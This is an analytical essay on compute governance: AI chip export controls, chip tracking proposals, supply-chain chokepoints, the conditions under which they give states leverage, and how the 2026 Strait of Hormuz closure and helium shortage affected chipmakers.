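# How compute governance depends on shipping, naval power and spare parts

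## What compute governance is and how AI chips are made

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence by controlling the computing power it runs on, or "compute", which in practice means large numbers of specialised AI chips. A government can track those chips, decide who gets them, or withhold them from a rival. The United States and the allies whose firms make the key machines and chips (the "controlling states") already withhold a good deal from China, the target state in most current debates. They built these policies while chips, machines and spare parts moved easily between a handful of countries. If ships, aircraft and spare parts stopped moving, whether a government could still control AI through chips would depend on what it wants to do with the chips and on how many borders a chip crosses before anyone can use it.

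### Why governments aim at chips

Discussions of compute governance usually start from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). It argues that compute is a better target for governance than the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it has four useful properties.

Compute is *detectable*. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in one large data centre, which draws a great deal of electricity. One estimate is that a data centre of the kind used to train GPT-4 probably draws more than 100 megawatts, and one count found only about 140 sites of that size in 2023. Compute is also *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can keep everyone else from using it, if necessary by cutting its power. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict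 the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute is *quantifiable*, because an inspector can count chips and measure their speed, their memory and the bandwidth between them, whereas talent is very hard to measure. Finally, the *supply is concentrated*. A few firms control several of the steps in making an AI chip, and newcomers need many years to join them. A step is called a chokepoint if very few suppliers control it and users cannot replace it quickly. Chokepoints are supposed to give leverage to the states that impose controls.

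Controlling compute gives only partial control over AI. Among the limits Sastry and colleagues list are that some dangerous models need little compute and that better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, collects estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A tenfold drop takes about two years at the slow end and about seven months at the fast end, so it is hard to predict how much time a chip control will gain.

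### The main proposals

Export controls on chips are the furthest along, since the US Commerce Department already runs them through its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's policy has moved in both directions within a year. Until January 2026, applications to sell China chips like Nvidia's H200, a strong AI chip though no longer the best, faced a presumption of denial. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips under set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to users in the United States or delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Jeffrey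 Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressed staff to speed up these approvals.

In November 2026 the department also tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already sell such access have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned firms in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the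 department never enforced.

Controls on chipmaking machines apply earlier in the supply chain and aim to make it harder for a state to produce its own chips. In December 2024 the bureau announced two rules with this stated goal, according to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. It also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. The rules extended American jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign firms make with American technology. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would go much further. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would ban exports of an entire class of lithography machine to China, restrict servicing as well as sales, and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington widened its own. The Netherlands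 is home to the most important supplier, and its government formally rejected the bill in November, calling its reach into other countries "unacceptable", as IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported.

Chip tracking is meant to deal with smuggling. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026 and notes that negotiators are working on it as part of the annual defence bill. The department could choose between site inspections, company statements and "pings". In a ping, as usually proposed, the chip answers a signal from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can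 be. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal training, seems right to object that the bill's inspections are "periodic", so a smuggler who knows the date can move chips back in time for the visit.

The chip industry is divided over whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member of that association, privately told the bill's cosponsor Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The evidence for this is thin, because Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not answer requests for comment.

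Controls could also be built into the chip. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on how many chips a user can link together, which would cap the size of a training run. They also consider hardware that lets an authority enforce rules remotely, and a scheme in which several parties must agree before a risky run can start. They stress that some of these ideas are much closer to ready than others, and that some still need basic research.

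The most ambitious proposal is an international ban on training runs above a set amount of compute. Barnett takes it from a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025). To make the ban checkable, states would gather all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, watch what those chips do, and track new chips from the factory so that only monitored sites receive them. They would also restrict research into training strong models with less compute, and let other states verify all these measures. Running existing models would stay legal. The plan focuses on training because a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) to train but only a few to run. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold, because so few plants make AI chips.

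### From design to data centre

An H200 is an *accelerator*, a chip specialised for the huge volume of simple arithmetic in AI. Nvidia's engineers lay out its tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a circuit into an exact layout and simulates how the circuit will behave. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market for this software. Nvidia then sends the layout to a *foundry*, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan.

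In the plant, called a *fab*, workers and robots build chips layer by layer on *wafers*, thin discs of very pure silicon. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects that layer's pattern onto the film. Other machines then etch the pattern into the surface, add new material and clean the wafer, and the cycle starts again. Because every layer depends on the ones beneath it, a fab needs all these types of machine in working order.

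Lithography limits how fine a chip's pattern can be, and shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. According to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the leading lithography suppliers that the MATCH Act targets are the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Only ASML makes EUV machines, which produce their light by firing a laser at droplets of tin. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* notes that less than 1% of the energy from the light source reaches the wafer, which helps explain why the technology took decades to develop. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

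A fab without EUV machines can still make fairly advanced chips by splitting one fine pattern across several coarser exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. The Chinese foundry SMIC used it in 2022 to make 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines. ("7 nanometres" is the name of a *process node*, a generation of manufacturing technology. Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips, but the number no longer matches the size of anything on the chip.) Multi-patterning takes extra work on every wafer and creates more chances to spoil it. DUV machines therefore matter for AI too, which is why American legislators now want to ban them.

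The processor can do arithmetic far faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it. A plant then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring between them, a step called *advanced packaging*. TSMC does most of this as well, using a process it calls CoWoS. Other firms build the packaged accelerators into servers, and operators install thousands of these in data centres with fast networks, cooling and a large power supply.

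*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper on supply-chain chokepoints, measures how concentrated each step is using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all market shares in per cent. A single supplier scores 100² = 10,000, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. For HBM, shares of 57, 22 and 21% would give 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174, which matches Akimitsu's figure.

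| Step | Who leads | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms | 74% | 2,030 |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia | 86% | not given |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms | 90% | not given |
| Chipmaking equipment, all types | Five firms | 70% | not given |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Most advanced fabrication | Plants in Taiwan | 92% | not given |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | about 57% | 4,174 |
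| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud computing | Three firms | 63% | 1,410 |
| Gallium production | China | 99% | 9,804 |

Most of these are market figures for 2025. Taiwan's share of fabrication is the least reliable number in the table and also one of the most quoted. It comes from a 2021 study, done before TSMC opened its advanced plant in Arizona, so the share today is probably somewhat lower. The packaging figure is newer and matters just as much, because a new fab in another country still depends on Taiwan if its chips have to be packaged there.

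Data centres are much less concentrated than the earlier stages of the supply chain. Chips also keep working when the supply of new ones stops, and the *installed base*, the chips and machines already delivered and in use, is large. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have about 14.3 million AI accelerators and China about 4.6 million, excluding smuggled chips. The forecast is old, and a raw count ignores that the American chips are faster on average, but it gives the order of magnitude.

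China dominates the other end of the chain. Refiners recover gallium, a metal used in some chips, as a by-product of processing aluminium ore, and nearly all of them are Chinese. Akimitsu points out that the ore is common and that the concentration comes from who built the refineries. Akimitsu also calculates that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. If gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add about 0.1%. But if the gallium does not arrive, the fab cannot make the chip at any price. The same reasoning applies to a cheap spare part for a lithography machine, because a fab would hardly notice a higher price for the part but a missing one could stop a production line.

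## The argument from chokepoints to leverage and the six conditions it needs

Proponents of compute governance argue that because only a few firms can supply a fab, the governments with authority over those firms can influence what other states do with AI. The argument has several steps, and someone could accept the early ones and still reject the last.

### From "few can make it" to "those few can shape what others do"

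Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who also worked on the paper by Sastry and colleagues, gives an unusually explicit version of the argument in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large numbers of top AI chips only to states that an international agency had found to follow agreed safety rules. A state that began to follow the rules could buy again. Belfield thinks the chip supply chain is arguably easier to control than the nuclear one. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

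Laid out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Only a few firms can make certain goods that advanced AI chips require.
2. A state that wants to compete in AI needs those goods and cannot replace them quickly.
3. A small group of governments has authority over the firms, and these governments are able and willing to stop the supply.
4. Stopping it would hurt the target more, or sooner, than it would hurt the governments that stop it.
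5. The target believes that supply will end if it refuses their demands and resume if it complies, so it changes its conduct.

Step 1 describes a chokepoint, which is a fact about suppliers. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines would be a chokepoint even if no Chinese firm wanted to buy them. How much a buyer depends on a supplier varies. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), the power of a chokepoint depends not only on market share but also on what switching would cost, how long it takes to qualify a new supplier, how much stock buyers hold and how long new capacity takes to build. Even where a rival chip exists, a buyer may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers to use it. A buyer with two years of stock and a partly tested substitute may depend less on a monopolist than a buyer with no stock depends on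 one of three suppliers.

A state that cuts off supply also hurts itself. The Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*, written in early 2023, cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that American firms would lose $83 billion a year and 124,000 jobs if their chip sales to China fell to zero. The Chamber lobbies for business and the figure is old, but the cost is real. A threat to cut off supply gives little leverage if carrying it out would hurt the threatener about as much as the target.

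Advantage means being ahead, which doesn't require anyone to change their conduct. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in advanced chips. A control with that aim succeeds if Chinese chips stay worse, whatever Beijing does, so step 5 is unnecessary. Advantage and leverage can also conflict. A government that wants a lead has reason never to lift the ban, and a target that expects the ban to last whatever it does has no reason to comply. Belfield noted in 2024 that the controls of the time cut China off from advanced chips altogether, whereas the proposed agreement would offer a way to regain access.

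Sastry and colleagues list three things a government can gain by controlling compute: *visibility* into who is developing AI, influence over the *allocation* of chips among projects, and *enforcement* of rules. A government can have a good deal of visibility at home without any leverage over other states, and influence over allocation mainly gives it an advantage. Enforcing rules against a foreign power requires the whole argument to hold.

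### Trade as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman made the classic case in 1945. In Akimitsu's summary, a large state steers its commerce toward smaller partners and then exploits the dependence this creates. Hirschman called this the "influence effect" of trade. The large state gains more influence when its partners would find the trade harder to replace or do without. Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a state uses trade to build up its own resources. In an article on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen sees the supply effect at work today, as governments stockpile rare earths, try to make their own chips and move trade toward friendly countries. In the chip dispute, the states imposing controls rely on the influence effect, and China can use the supply effect to weaken it.

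Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, adapted the idea to global networks. They observe that networks tend to grow unequal. A bank gains more from a payment service that most other banks already use, so newcomers join the biggest one and traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its network position to gain "a bargaining advantage". Leverage in this sense is different from a lead in AI.

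Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a service near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. The United States and its allies could shut a country's banks out of SWIFT if they agreed to. American agencies could collect a great deal of information from the internet, but Washington lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off from it. Farrell and Newman conclude that to exploit a hub, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it and suitable institutions at home. If the hubs lie in several countries, their governments may also have to cooperate.

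The theory only partly fits chips. Farrell and Newman distinguish hub power from simple dependence, in which one country needs a good from another and has no substitute supplier. ASML's hold over Chinese fabs looks closer to simple dependence. *Weaponized Interdependence* also takes its detailed evidence from bank messages and internet traffic, whereas a lithography machine has to travel by ship or aircraft. Internet traffic also depends on physical infrastructure. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two undersea cables off Egypt, and much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia went down. But nearly every step of chip production depends on physical deliveries.

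Farrell and Newman were also arguing against an older view, which they associate with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that economic ties make states vulnerable to each other and so make coercion less effective. Both views have some support in the chip industry. American firms dominate design, but *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that they depend on Asian fabs, memory and assembly. The fabs need foreign equipment and materials, and the equipment makers need specialised components from several countries. Whether the controlling states have leverage depends on how unequal these dependencies are, and that can change from one year to the next.

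### What has to be true

Proponents already state one of the conditions, that the controlling states stay united. Belfield writes that the controls rely on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and expects these countries to cooperate because they worry about Chinese capabilities and value their alliance with Washington. The Atlantic Council paper warned that firms in allied countries could "backfill", or take over the sales that American firms gave up. The Dutch government's rejection of the MATCH Act shows that this is still a concern.

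Unity would not be enough. Even if every ally agreed on every rule, the argument would need six more things to be true.

1. *Inputs.* The controlling states' chipmakers stay supplied with the energy, gases, metals and other materials they buy abroad. A government cannot offer or withhold chips that its firms are unable to make.
2. *Passage.* Ships and aircraft can reach the controlling states and leave them again. Otherwise the offer in step 5 is worth little, because a state that agreed to inspections could not collect its chips.
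3. *Taiwan.* Its fabs keep working and delivering. If they stopped, the controlling states would lose most of their own supply of AI chips together with the target's.
4. *Upkeep.* The target's machines need parts and service that only the controlling states provide. If they don't, denial can slow the growth of the target's chip industry but cannot stop the machines it already has.
5. *Time.* Substitutes come too late to help the target. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a Chinese supply chain was years, if not decades, away. Sastry and colleagues were more guarded and noted that the concentration of supply could change.
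6. *Reply.* The target cannot or will not answer with an equally painful embargo, or with force. As Akimitsu recounts, China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023. A year later it stopped American buyers from getting either metal, and gallium became much more expensive in the rest of the world.

Inputs, passage and Taiwan concern whether the controlling states can keep producing and delivering. Upkeep and time determine how much denial hurts the target, while a successful reply can undo the comparison in step 4. The conditions also affect one another. Using a chokepoint gives the target a reason to find substitutes. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts it this way: "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." Farrell and Newman noted early on that Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips after the United States cut the Chinese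 telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018.

### How long a stock lasts

Supply-chain engineers measure whether a lost supply will return in time by comparing how long a plant can keep going after a supplier fails, its "time to survive", with how long the supply takes to come back, the "time to recovery". Simchi-Levi's *Managing Risks and Disruptions in Automotive Supply Chain* describes how Ford used a model of this type to find risks it had not recognised. Ford could work out what the loss of a supplier would do before estimating how likely that loss was. Gilmore, a columnist for the trade publication Supply Chain Digest, gives the rule of thumb that a supply chain is very robust if time to survive exceeds time to recovery at every point along it.

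Suppose a fab holds a stock S of some input, uses it at a rate of u per day and still receives r per day. If r is smaller than u, the stock shrinks by u − r each day and lasts

T = S / (u − r)

days. A fab with 90 days' worth has S = 90u. If supply stops completely, T = 90u / u = 90 days. If the fab loses only a third of its supply, the daily gap is u/3 and the stock lasts 90u / (u/3) = 270 days.

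Let R be the day on which a replacement arrives. Denial bites only if T comes before R, and the shortage period is R − T. During the shortage the fab can still use whatever does arrive, so the total amount it goes without by day R is (u − r) × R − S. For a stock of 90 days and a replacement that takes a year, this gives:

| Supply lost | Stock runs out on day | Shortage period | Production lost, in full days |
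|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 275 days | 275 |
| Half | 180 | 185 days | about 93 |
| A third | 270 | 95 days | about 32 |
| A quarter | 360 | 5 days | about 1 |
| A fifth | 450 | none | 0 |

Losing a third of supply harms the fab about a ninth as much as a complete cut-off would. Partial embargoes are therefore much weaker than they look, which is the practical reason for wanting allied unity. A foreign firm that backfills, or a smuggler who gets through, raises r. A target with three months of stock would hardly be affected if others made up three quarters of the loss. An embargo that leaks this much hurts only if R is long.

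A fab requires hundreds of inputs and stops when the first essential one runs out, so its T is the shortest T among them. The formula suits things that fabs use up, such as gases and spare parts, better than it suits chips. An accelerator keeps working after the supply of new ones ends, but it falls behind newer chips. Belfield argues that top chips are hard to stockpile because a new generation can make them out of date within years or even months. How soon a chip embargo hurts a state therefore depends on the state's aims. A state that wants to run existing models can manage for a long time with the chips it has, but one that wants to train the world's best model may be at a disadvantage as soon as its rivals install the next generation.

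Both dates apply to the controlling states as well. In an invented case, Washington and its allies stop all shipments of spare parts to Chinese fabs, and China stops all gallium exports on the same day. Chinese fabs have 90 days of parts and need three years to make their own. Fabs in the controlling states have 180 days of gallium and need two years to get new refineries running. From day 90 to day 180 only China is short. From day 180 to day 730 both sides are short, and the outcome depends on which side can bear the shortage longer. After that the controlling states recover, and China waits another year.

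In this example the controlling states have a 90-day head start, which China could remove by buying another 90 days of parts in advance. That would cost very little for a cheap part, and public debate over a new export ban gives fabs plenty of warning. The controlling states could likewise stockpile gallium. Stockpiling is probably the cheapest way for either side to weaken the other's leverage, at least for inputs that are small, durable and inexpensive.

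### "Controls work by licence, not by warship"

There is a good argument that sea routes matter little here. *Book notes*, a LessWrong post on Edward Fishman's book *Chokepoints*, lists what used to make economic warfare difficult, including the need for several cooperating states and a naval blockade. Fishman, a former American sanctions official, thinks that has changed. He told the Lawfare podcast that the head of the US Treasury's sanctions office can now put more pressure on a country by signing a document than a naval ship outside its port once did.

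The book extract in Marketplace's *"Chokepoints" looks at the rewards and risks of modern U.S. economic warfare* (2025) gives an example. After Western governments put a price cap on Russian oil, nervous Turkish officials demanded extra proof that each tanker was fully insured before it could pass through a Turkish strait. Tankers piled up there because of a few paragraphs on the U.S. Treasury's website, more than five thousand miles away.

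Chip controls already work this way. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred American citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip production in China, a rule that did not depend on ships intercepting cargo. According to the Atlantic Council, hundreds of engineers from American companies, including the equipment makers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, suddenly left their posts at leading Chinese chip firms.

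This reply answers the objection that the controlling states would need to intercept cargoes bound for China. They can withhold chips, parts and engineers by law, so the passage condition covers only their own trade, and upkeep requires no force. The reply does much less for the other conditions. A licensing rule can forbid a delivery, but it cannot get helium to a fab or a finished chip out of Taiwan, and it does not slow down Chinese engineers who are working on a substitute. China can also require export licences, as it did with gallium.

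The power of a licence also depends on who needs to stay on good terms with the issuer. The Turkish officials were cautious about Western rules because they risked losing something by ignoring them. A Chinese parts maker with no American customers or suppliers has much less to lose.

### "The controls are only meant for peacetime"

Another defence is that nobody designed these controls for a war or a blockade. Farrell and Newman place economic coercion among the measures states use when unwilling to fight, and a tool for that purpose need not keep working during a war in the Taiwan Strait. A peacetime advantage would also carry over into a war. If China entered one with far fewer accelerators than the United States, it could not make up the difference quickly, even if no more chips reached either country.

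Limiting the claim to peacetime removes more of the conditions than the licence reply does. A wartime blockade of Taiwan or an attack on its fabs is no longer an objection, and the part of the reply condition that concerns force no longer applies. The upkeep and time conditions remain, because both concern what the target can do for itself in ordinary years. The risk of a retaliatory embargo also remains, because China restricted gallium in peacetime. The conditions on inputs and passage remain in a weaker form, because a war elsewhere can interrupt both. The Strait of Hormuz, for example, closed in 2026 for reasons unrelated to chips. A quarantine of Taiwan, meaning a selective closure that the state imposing it presents as law enforcement, would be hard to classify as peace or war.

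The peacetime defence also has to cover a long period. Belfield expects the proposed institutions to take years or decades to build. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that meters built into chips to count their computations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated for much longer than that, so a treaty that relied on such meters could come into force just as that concentration was declining.

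## Inputs to chip plants and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The first of the six conditions is that chipmakers in the controlling states can keep buying energy, gases and materials from abroad. At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The closure took about 30% of the world's helium off the market. Fabs need helium to make advanced chips and have no good substitute for it. The big chipmakers still kept their fabs running, and TSMC later earned the largest quarterly profit in its history. The condition held, but mostly for reasons that would not apply if ships could not reach the fabs themselves.

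### What goes by sea and what goes by air

Cargo tends to go by air when it is worth a lot for its weight. A bare, standard 300-millimetre silicon wafer weighs about 128 grams, so a very large fab that finishes 100,000 wafers a month turns out about 13 tonnes of silicon, which a single freight aircraft could carry. Natural gas is worth far less for its weight, and Taiwan's power stations burn a great deal of it. It arrives as a chilled liquid in tankers that hold around 70,000 tonnes each. Replacing one tanker would take 700 flights carrying 100 tonnes each.

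| Cargo | Usual route | What limits a stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Liquefied natural gas (LNG) for power stations | Sea | Needs chilled tanks and slowly boils off |
| Helium | Sea, as a liquid in insulated containers | A container keeps it cold for 35 to 48 days |
| Bulk chemicals such as sulphuric acid | Sea, or a plant near the fab | Tank space and purity |
| Light-sensitive coatings | Sea or air, refrigerated | Usually spoil within a year |
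| Masks, the plates that carry a layer's pattern | Air | Each works for one layer of one design |
| Machine modules and urgent spare parts | Mostly air | Expensive, and specific to a machine |
| Finished chips | Air | Newer generations make them out of date |

The division is rough, but it affects what a closure disrupts. Closing a strait stops tankers and container ships but not aircraft, which can usually fly around a war. A ship loaded in Qatar has no route out except through Hormuz. The closure therefore threatened the supply of gases to Asian fabs much more than their shipments of finished chips.

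Fuel for electricity had the shortest guaranteed supply. On 16 April, in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Wendell Huang told investors that Taiwan's government had secured enough LNG "through at least May", about six weeks ahead, and was still looking for more. Huang was more confident about gases and chemicals, including helium and hydrogen. TSMC buys them from several suppliers in different regions and had built up a safety stock, so it expected no near-term effect on its operations. The company did not say how many days the stock would last.

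Helium got most of the attention, but the war also threatened other inputs. The energy scholar Morgan Bazilian named sulphur alongside helium in the Payne Institute's *Iran war will have a medium-term impact on supply of important inputs* (2026). Refineries recover sulphur from oil and gas, and fabs clean wafers with sulphuric acid. Chan (2026) reported in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* that South Korea's government had put 14 chipmaking materials under watch because of the war.

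### Why fabs need helium

Fabs use helium mainly to carry away heat. An etching machine cuts a circuit pattern into a wafer by bombarding it with electrically charged gas in a near-vacuum, which heats the wafer. Etching speed varies with temperature, so a warm patch would come out with the wrong shape. The near-vacuum contains almost no gas to take the heat away, and the wafer touches its holder at only a few points. Fabs therefore blow helium into the gap between the back of the wafer and the holder to carry the heat off evenly. Helium also cools EUV lithography machines, according to *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June* (Zafar, 2026).

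Helium conducts heat about three times as well as neon and six times as well as nitrogen. Hydrogen conducts heat even better but can explode. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), a Penn State physicist guessed that neon might cost 10,000 times as much as helium. That figure looks too high, but neon is also scarce, and a fab that switched gases would have to retune its etching steps. Jong-hwan Lee, a professor of semiconductor devices at Sangmyung University in South Korea, told Chan that current processes have no viable replacement. Gavin Harper, a materials researcher at the University of Birmingham, calls helium a "fundamental physical constraint" in Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026).

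Helium is also difficult to store. Its atoms are small enough to leak through tiny gaps, so shippers cool it to a liquid at about −269 °C. Insulated containers keep it liquid for 35 to 48 days, after which it warms, turns back into gas and escapes through pressure valves. A container that spent 30 days at sea would have 5 to 18 days left for ports, roads and delays. A navy or coastguard could therefore ruin the cargo just by delaying the ship for three weeks.

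Only salt caverns can store large amounts of helium for long. Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* counts just three big ones in the world, in Texas, Germany and Russia. The newest, owned by the gas supplier Linde in Beaumont, Texas, can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet (about 85 million cubic metres). That is more than the 81 million cubic metres produced last year by the United States, the largest producer. None of the three is near the fabs of Taiwan, South Korea or Japan.

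### How the shortage developed

Producers separate helium from natural gas, and all of Qatar's helium comes from Ras Laffan, the largest LNG plant in the world. Qatar's state gas company stopped production there on 2 March after Iranian drone attacks. Two days later it declared *force majeure*, a legal notice that events outside its control prevented it from delivering. Iran struck the site again on 18 and 19 March. The company then reported damage that would take years to repair and cut its annual helium exports by 14%.

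The damage to the plant reduced the world's helium supply much less than the halt in production and the closure of the strait did. Qatar makes about 30% of the world's helium, so the damage, which cut its exports by 14%, removed about 4% of world supply. While the plant was idle and ships could not pass, nearly all of the 30% was missing. Most of the lost supply could therefore return once the strait opened and the plant restarted, long before the repairs were complete.

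Taiwan looked like the most exposed customer. Its chipmakers got nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% in 2021, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Rare gases also include neon and a few others, so helium's share may differ somewhat. South Korea got about 65% of its helium from Qatar, according to the credit-rating agency Fitch.

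Under the stock formula from the previous section, a fab with 90 days of helium can continue for 90 / 0.46 = 196 days if it loses 46% of its supply, and for 90 / 0.88 = 102 days if it loses 88%. Over four years, Taiwan's buyers had therefore roughly halved the time they would have to find another supplier. On these assumed numbers, a Taiwanese fab that lost 88% of its supply on 2 March and found no replacement would have run out on 12 June.

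The shock reached Asia slowly, because helium containers that had left Qatar before the war were still arriving weeks later. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, told Chan in late March that nobody had run out yet and that the first months would probably be the worst, while the industry moved its containers. About 200 were stuck in the Middle East. They cost about $1 million each and there were few spares elsewhere, so a supplier with helium in Texas might have had no container to ship it in. Spot prices (for immediate delivery outside long-term contracts) had already doubled, though spot sales normally make up only about 2% of the market.

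Russia, another large producer, tightened helium supply further in April by imposing temporary export controls to protect its own users (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026). American and European sanctions already barred Russian helium. Even so, UBS analysts predicted only "limited disruption" to TSMC's production (ARY News, *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'*, 2026).

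The crisis seemed to be easing in June, when American and Iranian officials were negotiating and Qatar was sending empty gas carriers back through the strait for the first time in months. But the helium shortage was still raising prices. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest supplier of industrial gases, announced that its helium prices would rise by more than 30% on average from July, as DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reported. Also in June, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned that helium was an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips. The fighting escalated again in July.

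On 10 July China banned helium exports with immediate effect. Its commerce ministry called the ban temporary and gave no reason. According to ABC News' *China blocks exports of helium* (2026), China produces 15% or less of the helium it uses and imports much of the rest from Qatar. Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, thought Beijing was securing supplies for its own chipmakers rather than making a political point. He expected little effect abroad because China exports so little helium. That seems right, since few foreign buyers had depended on Chinese helium, whereas they had almost no other source of gallium when China restricted it.

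American suppliers filled much of the gap. By mid-July, about four and a half months after Ras Laffan stopped, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were all buying more helium and related gases from the United States than from any other country (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). At the end of July, chipmakers in the three countries had still avoided broad disruption, but they had swapped one dependence for another (Wang 2026, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*).

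The helium shortage has not ended. On 18 October CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* (2026) described American industry as "desperate for answers". On 23 October the US Energy Department put helium on its list of critical materials, which gives producers access to more federal financing. The government used to own a large helium reserve in Texas, but in 2013 Congress ordered its sale, which closed in 2024. Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) describes the shortage as worse outside the United States.

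In early November about 30% of the world's helium supply was still missing. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that users were "just trying to wait out" the shortage. She had not heard of any company closing a plant. The clearest sign of rationing came from Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, which said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries.

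### What it cost the chipmakers

An executive at GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that does not make the most advanced chips, expected the disruption to take about half a percentage point off the company's profit margin in each remaining quarter of 2026, according to *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026). That is $5 million on a billion dollars of sales. Hutcheson, an industry analyst at TechInsights, called the disruption a "nothing burger" in May. Hutcheson was assessing their own March prediction that chipmakers would cope, and ten weeks was early to judge, but the results published since then mostly support that view.

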